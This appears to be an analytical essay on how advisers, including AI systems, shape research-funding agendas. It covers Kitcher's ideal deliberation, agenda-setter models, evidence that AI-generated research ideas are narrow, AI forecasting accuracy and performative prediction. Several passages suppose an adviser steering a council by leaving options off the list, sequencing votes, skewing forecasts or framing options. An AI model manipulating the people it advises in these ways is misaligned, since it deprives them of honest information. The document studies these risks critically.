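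A research council's records raise the same difficulty. If they contain no rejected battery proposals, a reader can't tell whether battery researchers expected rejection and didn't apply, an official discouraged them over the phone, or nobody had thought of the battery.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The difference matters for research advice. A conflict-of-interest rule may catch an adviser who hides the battery option to protect the vaccine, but does nothing about a panel of honest experts who all trained on vaccines. Bachrach and Baratz did allow that people can dominate without knowing it, simply because nobody has seriously challenged their position.

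Their account works best when somebody has a grievance that others suppress. In research, there may be no grievance to suppress. People who would benefit from a battery can't complain about its absence if they don't know that anyone could build one, and Kitcher's deliberators start out with this kind of ignorance.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

Agenda power is easier to measure when voters must approve the proposer's budget. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that proposes a budget for residents to approve or reject in a referendum. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The body wants the largest budget it can get.

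For example, suppose the fallback budget is 20 million and the median voter, who has as many people wanting more as wanting less, would like 40 million. Suppose also that voters care only about how far a budget is from their ideal. The median voter is then indifferent between 20 million and 60 million, and everyone who wants more than 40 million prefers 60 million to 20 million. If indifferent voters say yes, as they do in the model, a proposal of 60 million passes. A rival proposal of 40 million would beat it, so the body gets the extra 20 million only because no one else can make a proposal.

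The proposer benefits from a bad fallback. It could obtain at most 50 with a fallback of 30, but 80 with a fallback of zero. For this reason Romer and Rosenthal were sceptical of zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their programmes from scratch every five years. If the only alternative to an agency's proposal is no programme at all, legislators may accept a very large programme. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

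A research adviser has similar leverage if it can limit a council's choice to one enormous telescope or the end of the national astronomy programme. A longer list doesn't necessarily help, because if the adviser lists budgets of 20, 60 and 90, the council still can't pick 40.

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. In the model, voters vote once on a single quantity and know exactly what they will get. The proposer knows what the voters want, has no competitors and cannot alter the fallback. Research funding rarely meets these conditions. A council that rejects a telescope can ask for a cheaper design next year, and other scientists can suggest projects. But an adviser may be able to make the fallback seem worse than it is by describing what will happen to the field without the money.

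Nobody knows exactly what research will deliver, either. Lupia (1992) models a situation closer to this one, in which voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. Deliberators are usually in that position, since they can visit an existing laboratory but have to rely on someone else's account of what a new one would find.

### Several projects and several votes

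A research agenda also sets more than one number, because it divides money among many projects, and this gives a proposer much more control over the outcome. When a choice has two or more dimensions, usually no option beats every other in a majority vote. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that someone who controls the order of the votes can then lead a majority from any starting point to any other, as long as voters simply pick whichever of two options they prefer at each step.

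Suppose three deliberators are dividing 100 million among the vaccine, the battery and the dark-matter study. Each has a different favourite and cares only about how much money that project gets. The adviser favours the dark-matter study.

| | Vaccine | Battery | Dark-matter study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| After the first vote | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| After the second vote | 0 | 5 | 95 |

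The first proposal gives more to the vaccine and the dark-matter study, so it passes with two of the three votes. The second passes because the battery's supporter would rather have 5 million than nothing. If the adviser then closes the discussion, the dark-matter study keeps 95 million, although two of the three deliberators were better off at the start and would vote to go back.

The vaccine's supporter could have prevented this by looking one step ahead and rejecting the first proposal. But foresight is not always enough. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled voters who do look ahead and a proposer who cannot commit to future proposals. The proposer makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to whatever the earlier votes have left in place. If preferences meet a condition called manipulability, she gets her favourite outcome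 in every equilibrium, wherever the series starts. The authors show that problems of dividing money meet this condition.

Kitcher's procedure is partly protected against this. His arbitrator compares every division of the money at once, so there is no sequence to exploit, and his deliberators take one another's needs seriously, so the vaccine's supporter would hesitate to leave the battery with no funding. Neither safeguard helps a project that nobody listed. Real councils do decide in sequence, one committee and one year at a time, but an adviser seldom controls both the order of the proposals and when they stop. The theorems describe what a proposer could get with complete control, so they don't estimate what an ordinary adviser gets.

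### How early neglect raises later costs

An omission can still have an effect after someone corrects it. Kitcher calls this the Nonrepresentational Ratchet and illustrates it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* with the contraceptive pill. He imagines that, before research began, men would have preferred a pill for women, while women would have preferred one for men. Whoever set the priorities ignored most of the women, and scientists developed the female pill. Women can now choose between it and much cruder contraceptives, so it seems an excellent solution.

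Later, people recognise the omission and put roughly equal resources into both pills. The female pill has a head start, so a male pill will still be worse on price and side effects taken together. Women who would prefer a male pill if the two were equal in these respects may now prefer the female one. They never get the choice they wanted, even though none of their choices is irrational.

Kitcher presents this only as a possible history of the pill. He says it would take detailed sociological work to find out whether it is right, and he suspects that people's actual preferences were much more complicated, mainly because of questions about who controls contraception.

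The same thing can happen in the three-line example. Suppose the adviser leaves out the battery, the council funds the vaccine, and a year's progress raises the vaccine's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.36, bringing its score to 21.6. When the adviser lists the battery the following year, still at 20 points, the vaccine wins again. The list is now complete and the deliberators choose correctly, so an auditor who looked only at the second year would find nothing to criticise.

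The ratchet works only if research on a project makes further research on it cheaper or more promising. It often does, since funding pays for equipment and training. But the vaccine research might reach a dead end, or a laboratory abroad might develop the battery in the meantime. A council that knows about the original omission could also pay the extra cost of catching up.

### What AI systems put on a list

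*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence about the lists that AI systems produce. Tang and Yang collected 219,655 AI-generated research ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. In each run, they gave an AI system the titles and abstracts of five published papers from one area and asked it for a novel idea.

Tang and Yang compared five agent frameworks, which are programs that take a language model through a series of steps, and ran each with five language models. The simplest, zero-shot, prompts the model once. AIScientist has the model criticise and revise its own idea. ResearchAgent has it develop a problem, a method and an experiment in turn. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between rival hypotheses. All except zero-shot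 could search for more papers, though none published after the starting papers.

To measure breadth, they summarised the research question and method of each idea or paper and turned each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A set's breadth is the average cosine distance between all pairs of its vectors. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as their directions diverge.

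| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated citation impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less broad than the human papers, which for this comparison were the starting papers themselves. The other rows use later papers that cite at least one starting paper. The gap in breadth appeared with every framework and model, and in every field except mathematics. Ideas from different models also overlapped considerably, which limits what a second AI opinion can add.

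Tang and Yang found that only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. In one case, the five starting papers were about how neural networks can learn connections between distant points in a graph, and all five frameworks proposed another method for the same problem. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

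This suggests that whoever picks the starting papers has a lot of power over the agenda. Roughly nine ideas in ten kept a question that the papers already contained, so choosing the papers largely meant choosing the questions. A ministry that gives an AI adviser five papers on vaccines should expect new ways to make vaccines and probably won't hear about the battery. If it uses papers from its own past projects, it will mostly get the same questions back. The ministry may still feel it has consulted an outsider, because the methods will be new.

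Searching for more papers seems to somewhat reduce the influence of the starting papers on the ideas. Zero-shot ideas had an average distance of 0.265 from the starting papers, while the averages for the four frameworks that could search ranged from 0.313 to 0.382. But those frameworks also differ from zero-shot in other ways, so search may not explain the whole difference.

The instructions probably account for part of the narrowness. Every framework's instructions called for novelty, but the zero-shot prompt also called for an idea "grounded in the literature above", and ResearchAgent's prompt instructed the model to keep one of the five papers as its focal point. A person given these instructions might also have stayed close to the papers. The comparison with later human papers is also uneven, because a human paper needed to cite only one of the five, whereas the AI systems received all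 five as their starting context. With a hundred starting papers, or only a description of a social need, the systems might have produced more new questions. Tang and Yang used five because longer inputs would not fit in most of the frameworks.

Nearly all the runs used fairly small models, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accounted for 2,400 of the 232,800 attempted runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Its ideas were the least broad of any model's, with a breadth score of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. This is some evidence against the hope that a stronger model will produce a wider list, but it comes from one model and a small sample.

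The impact figures are the weakest part of the study. Unpublished ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each idea the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, its predictions correlated only weakly (0.155) with the papers' actual scores. The labels for new questions are better but still rough. Three language models that repeated the labelling all agreed in 74% of cases.

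In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi suggests a further reason to expect familiar ideas from a research recommender, an AI system that predicts discoveries or suggests what to study. Such systems learn from published research, which is what remains after funders, journals and scientists' own career strategies have filtered out many other ideas. If a council left the battery off its list ten years ago, there may be no battery papers for the system to learn from. Khosrowi also warns of foreclosure, where a recommender draws people away from worthwhile research they would otherwise have pursued. Tang and Yang's results don't show this happening, because their study measured the advice and nobody in it had to decide what to fund after reading it.

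### Scientists who use AI

The list may also narrow without an AI adviser, if using AI in their work changes which projects scientists propose. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957. They represented papers as vectors, drew batches of AI and non-AI papers, and measured the diameter of the space that each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for the typical AI batch than for the typical non-AI batch. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

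Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted AI more in topics with more available data, which makes sense because most AI methods need a lot of it. How popular a topic was, how much impact it had before and how highly funders ranked it had little to do with adoption. Scientists also have strong career reasons to choose topics where AI works. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

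If scientists follow these incentives, deliberators will hear more proposals from fields with plenty of data and fewer on topics where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. This can happen without anyone removing options from the list, and it is closer to the general bias that Debnam wanted to separate from covert control.

AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so the 4.63% figure does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics than it otherwise would. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, might well look narrower than papers that don't. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data come from the decades before large language models, when using AI usually meant classifying images or finding patterns in measurements. They describe their results for the newest systems as preliminary.

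### Making AI suggestions more varied

Some of the narrowness in AI-generated lists of research ideas comes from how people ask for them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 combine concepts from research on language models into 300 ideas. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. The score was 56.5 when they made 300 separate requests, and 197.9 when they asked for all 300 ideas at once, so that each new idea was generated with the earlier ones in context. An adviser who doesn't know this could easily give deliberators a list with less than a third of the variety that the same model can produce.

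Artiles and colleagues also built a system to look for ideas researchers are unlikely to have. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring concepts, which they call idea atoms. One model learned which atoms plausibly belong together in a paper and gives each combination a coherence score. A second model learned which combinations are close to the past work of groups of authors. The system treats a combination as unavailable if it is far from every group's past work.

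The system scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms by (1 − *β*) × *coherence* + *β* × *unavailability*, after putting both quantities on a common scale. At *β* = 0 it picks the combinations most like existing papers, and at *β* = 1 it picks the ones researchers are least likely to think of, whether or not they make sense. Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7 and had Claude write up the 300 best combinations as short proposals. The proposals had a Vendi score (a measure of variety) of 225.2, about 14% higher than Claude's best result. Picking combinations at random scored 250.4, so getting variety is easier than keeping the ideas worth pursuing.

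The evidence on that point is thinner. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each read one idea from each method. The system's ideas and Claude's both averaged 4.03 for overall quality, and the random ones averaged 3.75. Ten ratings per method are too few to tell whether the methods differ in quality.

In a larger test, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and had it rank 1,143,135 combinations. With *β* at 0, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers in 2025, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. But most of these 762 had also appeared in earlier papers. The system found 29 of the 1,411 combinations that were new in 2025. Raising *β* to 0.4 increased this to 40, about three times as many as expected by chance, but at 0.9 the system found none of the 2025 combinations. The test is somewhat unfair to unusual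 ideas because it counts only those that somebody took up within a year. Still, it shows that the system can pick out some new combinations that researchers go on to use.

A varied list may also become less varied once work begins. Artiles and colleagues passed ten ideas from each method to an automated research system that refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ideas were about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, but eight of the finished reports were. None of the new system's ideas drifted in this way. If an AI system also carries out the projects, a research council may need to do more than check the list's variety when it arrives.

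The new system can only recombine concepts that already appear in the papers it has processed, so it could not have suggested the first battery to a field whose papers had never mentioned one. It has been tested in only one field, and two of its authors co-founded Tiptree Systems, which funded the work and develops commercial research-discovery tools. Like Tang and Yang, Artiles and colleagues studied the suggestions but did not test whether seeing them would change a funding panel's choices.

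For every such list, somebody also has to decide which papers the system reads and how far *β* should push it from familiar ideas, and somebody has to cut 300 proposals down to the number a panel has time to discuss. Artiles and colleagues add that their method cannot tell a combination nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid for ethical or safety reasons. They recommend screening the results before release, especially in fields where research could do harm. Kitcher leaves moral limits to the deliberators, but the person doing the screening would set some of those limits before the deliberators saw the list.

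## Forecasting feasibility, cost and benefit

Even with a complete list, the arbitrator needs a probability for each project. In the three-line example, raising the vaccine's probability from 0.30 to 0.34 put it ahead of the battery. The two projects tie when the vaccine's probability is one third, where 60 × *p* equals the battery's 20 points.

Two smaller errors can have the same effect. If the vaccine's estimate is 0.02 too high and the battery's is 0.02 too low, the vaccine scores 60 × 0.32 = 19.2 and the battery 50 × 0.38 = 19.0. Few experts would claim to know a vaccine's chances to within two percentage points. If they gave a range of 0.25 to 0.40, its score could be anything from 15 to 24, and the scores alone would not show which project is better.

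The result is this sensitive because the two projects are almost equally good, which also limits the damage. Funding the vaccine by mistake loses 2 points out of 20, though that loss may matter more to people waiting for a battery than to the arbitrator. To get the dark-matter study funded, an adviser would have to raise its chance from 0.50 to above 0.67, a much bolder claim, and the deliberators would lose 5 points. So a small error in a probability can change which project wins, but it can't make the expected result much worse unless the early lead grows, as in Kitcher's ratchet.

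Errors about cost can matter more. Suppose each project costs 100 million and the whole budget is 100 million. If an adviser puts the battery's cost at 105 million, the council can't afford it whatever its score, and the vaccine wins even if every probability is correct. Kitcher's arbitrator draws up an agenda for every possible budget, so the ideal deliberators would see that another 5 million would make the battery affordable, but a council with a fixed budget might never consider a larger one.

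Experts with nothing to gain can easily differ by this much. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody was defending their own work. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only the judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. Some had simply misread a proposal, while others disagreed about how well a technique would work. They were rating overall quality, so the study doesn't show how far apart their probabilities would have been.

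### What Congress heard about the genome

A forecast can also mislead by leaving out an outcome or its timing. Kitcher makes this complaint about the public case for the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence human DNA. The project's champions emphasised medical breakthroughs when they testified to the US Congress. People took this to mean that ways to prevent and treat diseases were within easy reach, partly because the champions sometimes said so and partly because the public expected it.

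Kitcher thought the first practical result would be a great many new genetic tests, and that doctors could usually do little about the risks these tests found. Patients would get painful news, often without effective counselling. The tests might lead to new kinds of discrimination, and more prenatal testing would probably mean more abortions. According to Kitcher, nobody pointed this out to Congress or the public.

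Most of the scientists wanted the project for a different reason. They expected it to help biologists answer large questions about physiology, development and evolution, and to produce medical benefits only after a very long time. Kitcher calls this reasoning "eminently justifiable and probably correct", and thinks citizens who understood it might well have approved the same research. The project may therefore have deserved funding, even though Congress funded it for mistaken reasons.

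Kitcher calls this the problem of false consciousness, and he thinks it does harm even when the choice of project is right. Scientists come under pressure to produce quick medical results, and few people worry about insurance or genetic discrimination if they believe cures are coming soon.

The arbitrator's formula can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the deliberators give a weight of 80 to new treatments and −10 to tests without treatments, which they would rather not have. If the chances are 0.2 and 0.9, the project scores 16 − 9 = 7. If nobody mentions the tests, it scores 16, even though every probability the deliberators heard was correct.

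The formula also doesn't include dates. Unless the wish list distinguishes a treatment within ten years from a treatment at any time, an adviser can defend a high probability by pointing to the distant future, while listeners assume it applies to the next few years.

Kitcher was also forecasting, because his book came out in 2001, two years before the project finished, and he couldn't use its medical results as evidence. He relied on the record of earlier research into the molecular causes of disease, which had brought a few partial successes and some cautionary failures. That record was a good reason to doubt quick cures. It is harder to judge how wrong the promises were, because "around the corner" gives no date or probability. A new treatment decades later could support the project's champions or Kitcher, depending on how soon the champions meant.

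### How well AI predicts social experiments

Several recent studies have tested whether AI can predict the result of an experiment from its description. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that economists register before running a trial and had the models predict the results without web access. Vivalt counted only papers that came out after a model's training data ended.

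The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 results from 21 papers. Vivalt measured the errors in standard deviations so that effects on different outcomes could be compared. The median error was 0.053. The average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing no effect.

The models also gave a range for each result, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. Such ranges would be useful to Kitcher's arbitrator, who has to know which estimates to rely on.

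An adviser with good forecasts must still choose which number to report. Vivalt compared picking the top tenth of effects by their average forecast with picking them by the upper end of their range. Between 21% and 40% of the picks changed, depending on the model. Reporting upper ends rather than averages favours long shots over safe projects, though some effects have a high upper end only because the trial is small and its result will be noisy.

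Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks instead of human forecasters. The trials had unusually detailed plans, which may have made their results easier to predict. The main analysis included only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans, mostly because the papers didn't report a clearly matching result for the rest.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and calculated the predicted effects from the simulated answers. These predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted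 and real effects. Correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data. But it consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

### Predicting and choosing machine-learning experiments

In machine learning, models make the opposite error by underestimating large effects. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing a program on eight standard tasks, such as recognising dog breeds. AI models had proposed the ideas and carried them out. Five models then predicted how much each idea would change the program's score. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the real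 changes (R² = 0.49). All five underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that if Opus 5.5 picked one idea from a long list, its pick would achieve, on average, about 70% of the best idea's gain. But their test may be easier than a funding panel's job. They had asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse, and telling harmful changes from helpful ones is probably easier than ranking proposals that all aim to help.

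The direction of the errors matters because the arbitrator compares fields. If a model understated every benefit in machine learning by 40%, it would still rank the machine-learning projects correctly. But if it also overstated the benefits of social programmes, its forecasts would shift money from machine learning to social programmes, even if it ranked the projects within each field correctly.

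An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), tested human experts and an AI system on the similar problem of predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system searched earlier papers and used a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past comparisons. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The gap amounts to seven pairs, so its size is uncertain.

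Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 ideas from a project whose results had never been public, and it was right 63.6% of the time. In 2025, models without the special training did no better than chance. The newer models in Bansal and colleagues' study also lacked that training but did much better than chance on a different task.

Running a research project involves deciding what to try next as well as forecasting individual experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this broader skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program did all the coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The benchmark for each problem was the best attempt by a group of 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind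 and Oxford.

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as that benchmark to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that it was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Models could check their progress against a clear score, which many real projects lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the human experts always had the score.

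In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments after seeing how earlier ones in the same series had turned out. Some error is unavoidable, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed about half the gap between this minimum and the error from predicting no change from the last score. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

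### Predictions in the natural sciences

The evidence from physics, chemistry and biology is weaker and comes from older models. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in these fields. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%.

The experts, however, could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated a question. An arbitrator would therefore have found the experts more useful, even though some models gave more correct answers overall.

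Vivalt's models were much better calibrated. They were mostly newer but were also predicting economic trials, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to progress.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict if a given advance would happen by a certain date, a task closer to filling in the arbitrator's column of probabilities. They built their questions from 4,760 scientific findings, some with the claim altered to make it false. GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, was right 49.1% of the time, while answering no to every question would have scored 57%. But it was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance. On average, it predicted that advances would come more than nine months later than they did. In one case it predicted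 November 2029 for a finding about painkillers that had appeared in December 2025.

I don't think the 49.1% shows that AI can't judge whether research is feasible. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on findings from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably seen. The questions were also very narrow. One was whether a method would show that a particular class of drug strengthens the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing certain side effects. A model could reasonably rate such research as promising and still assign a low probability to anyone publishing that exact result by the end of the year.

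All the questions were also based on published findings. A funding council needs to know how many similar projects failed, and it can't learn that from a collection of successes and altered copies of them.

### Long-run value

These tests are possible because the answers are soon known, but the value of a whole field may take decades to become clear. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each participant a problem to work on, and they note that their results don't cover choosing problems worth solving, which is most of what a research council has to do.

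*TASTE* comes closer to that choice, but nobody had carried out the proposals, so Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences as the correct answers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched those preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. A model that matched them every time would reproduce the researchers' taste, including any habit of preferring familiar methods.

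Citations are another possible measure, since they accumulate for every paper without a panel's judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned to judge research from citations, mainly by reading titles and abstracts. The paper acknowledges that some work attracts few citations at first but becomes very influential later. A model trained on early citations may underrate such work. *PreScience* (2026), a set of forecasting tests based on AI research, includes citation prediction but describes citations as a limited signal of impact. It also warns that people could misuse wrong predictions when making decisions.

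Kitcher's *Organizing Inquiry* raises a deeper difficulty. Scientific advances change what counts as significant, so people looking back may value a result very differently from those who funded it. Suppose the battery fails but the attempt reveals an unexpected property of a common metal that becomes the basis of a new field. The deliberators could not have put that property on their wish list, and no expert could have given it a probability, so the score of 20 would have been far too low even though nobody made a bad forecast.

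Kitcher's deliberators look at past performance when deciding which experts to trust, and a forecaster builds up a record fastest on short projects. A system that has correctly predicted hundreds of experiments may get the same trust when it estimates what dark-matter research will be worth in fifty years, although nothing in its record bears on that. If the deliberators instead ignore every forecast without a relevant record behind it, they may favour short projects simply because they know more about them.

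### Forecasts that change the result

In all these tests, the predictions did not affect the results. But a forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people act on it. Such forecasts are called performative. In Khosrowi's example, a model predicts that a bank will run short of money, so customers withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. A performative forecast can also make itself wrong. If a model predicts a severe epidemic, people may stay at home, and fewer of them fall ill than predicted.

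Research forecasts can work like the bank prediction. Suppose a council funds the battery only if its forecast chance of success is above 0.3, and the real chance is 0.4 with funding and zero without it. The council will fund the battery if its adviser forecasts 0.4 and won't if the adviser forecasts zero, so either forecast will be exactly right.

The usual way of scoring forecasts even gives the second adviser a better score. It squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The forecast of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, because the battery will either work or not, while the forecast of zero has no error.

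Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Machine learning normally looks for the prediction rule with the smallest average error on a fixed population. They let the population respond to the rule. If *θ* is the rule and *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of outcomes once people have responded to it, the average error is

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*),

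where *z* is an outcome and *ℓ* measures how wrong the rule was about it. They call this average the performative risk. A rule is performatively stable if no other rule would do better on the outcomes that it produces itself. Both battery forecasts are stable, so an adviser who started with either one and kept learning from the results would never have a reason to change it. The forecast of zero has the lowest performative risk, and it guarantees that there will be no battery.

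A council can avoid this trap by asking how likely the project is to succeed if funded, which is what Kitcher's experts estimate. The forecast may still affect that chance, for instance by attracting good researchers to the field or putting them off.

### Khosrowi's five effects

Many research recommenders predict which topics scientists will take up or which discoveries they will make, not whether a project would succeed if funded. Khosrowi asks how such a system could change research if scientists act on its predictions. He distinguishes five effects by dividing possible discoveries into those worth pursuing and those not, and comparing what scientists would pursue with and without the system.

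| Effect | What changes because of the system |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Scientists make a discovery sooner than they otherwise would |
| Expansion | They take up worthwhile research that they would have missed |
| Misdirection | They take up research that isn't worth pursuing |
| Foreclosure | They don't pursue worthwhile research that they otherwise would have |
| Prevention | They avoid research that isn't worth pursuing |

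Developers usually test these systems on past papers, which the predictions could not have influenced. Good accuracy on those papers suggests that a system has learned something about how scientists choose topics, or about the world they study. Khosrowi argues that accuracy means much less once scientists use the system. If it predicts a surge of dark-matter research and laboratories switch to dark matter in response, the prediction comes true even if the switch misdirects their work. If it predicts that battery research will die out and battery researchers give up in response, that prediction also comes true, even if the research was worth doing.

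Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Scientists who expect too much competition on a topic the system recommends may avoid that topic. The system would then look inaccurate even if the topic was an excellent choice for somebody.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to measure this kind of influence in *Performative Power* (2022). They had digital platforms in mind and asked how much a platform could change people's behaviour by changing its predictions. For *n* people, performative power is

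*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[*d*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ(*f*))],

where *z*ᵢ is what person *i* does now, *z*ᵢ(*f*) is what the same person would do if the platform switched to rule *f*, and *d* is the distance between the two. "Sup" means that we take the rule with the largest average effect. Suppose a recommender advises 100 laboratories, and the most disruptive change it could make to its forecasts would lead 15 of them to switch topics. If a switch counts as 1 and no switch as 0, its performative power is 0.15. The definition covers what a system could do, so a recommender can have a lot of power even if nobody intends to steer anyone.

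Khosrowi thinks the accuracy of a recommender that scientists already use partly reflects its framing power. He doesn't estimate how large that power is, and he accepts that widespread use of such systems is still mostly speculation. Measuring it would require an experiment, such as giving a recommender to some laboratories but not to similar ones. Comparing the groups would show how many laboratories changed topics because of the recommender, but someone would still have to judge whether the new topics were better.

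### Why a likely topic may not be a good one

A system's ability to predict what scientists will study is also easy to overrate. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares models' forecasts of research ideas with the papers that later appeared. One model, Qwen2.5, matched more papers but also made broader forecasts, and a forecast as broad as "better batteries" will match some paper almost every year. The paper concludes that its results leave open whether the models had anticipated anything both precise and new.

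Khosrowi argues that even a perfect prediction of what scientists will study would not show what they should study. A system might correctly predict that scientists will connect two ideas because the laboratories working on them are well connected or because the topic is well funded, but neither fact makes the connection worth exploring. He finds that developers often move from predicting research to recommending it without noticing the difference. Mario Krenn and colleagues, for example, described predicting what scientists will work on as a crucial first step towards suggesting high-impact topics.

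An idea also isn't worth pursuing just because scientists would otherwise miss it, so a score like Artiles and colleagues' measure of unavailability can't justify a recommendation by itself. Khosrowi thinks a recommendation needs an independent standard. People have to know which values the recommendation serves and agree that they are the right ones, and following it has to promote those values. He doubts that people can always settle the values beforehand.

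Scientists know their fields, so within a narrow field, a prediction of which topics they will choose may be a reasonable guide to what is worth studying. But a system that learns from past choices also learns the biases that Kitcher saw in scientists and funders, and if it presents them as forecasts, they may look like facts about the future.

The arbitrator's formula has no term for a forecast of what scientists will work on. Suppose a recommender reports a 90% chance that scientists will work on the vaccine next year and a 20% chance that they will work on the battery. These numbers don't measure whether either project would succeed or how much anyone wants it. If an official enters them in the probability column, the vaccine scores 54 and the battery 10.

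## Describing the options

An adviser can list every project, report every probability correctly and still change the result, because deliberators set their weights after hearing someone describe what each project would do for them. In the three-line example, raising the vaccine's weight from 60 to 67 put it ahead of the battery. The dark-matter study would need a larger increase, from 30 to above 40.

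Framing is describing the same options in a way that makes some features weigh more with the listener than others. It is harder to object to than hiding an option or giving a wrong forecast, because Kitcher wants his deliberators to change how much weight they give each feature when they learn why a question matters.

### Wordings that mean the same thing

A 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure are the same forecast, and the arbitrator's formula treats them identically. But deliberators may want a project less after hearing the chance of failure. The wording could also affect their votes at the end of Kitcher's procedure, when they vote on whole agendas, some riskier than others.

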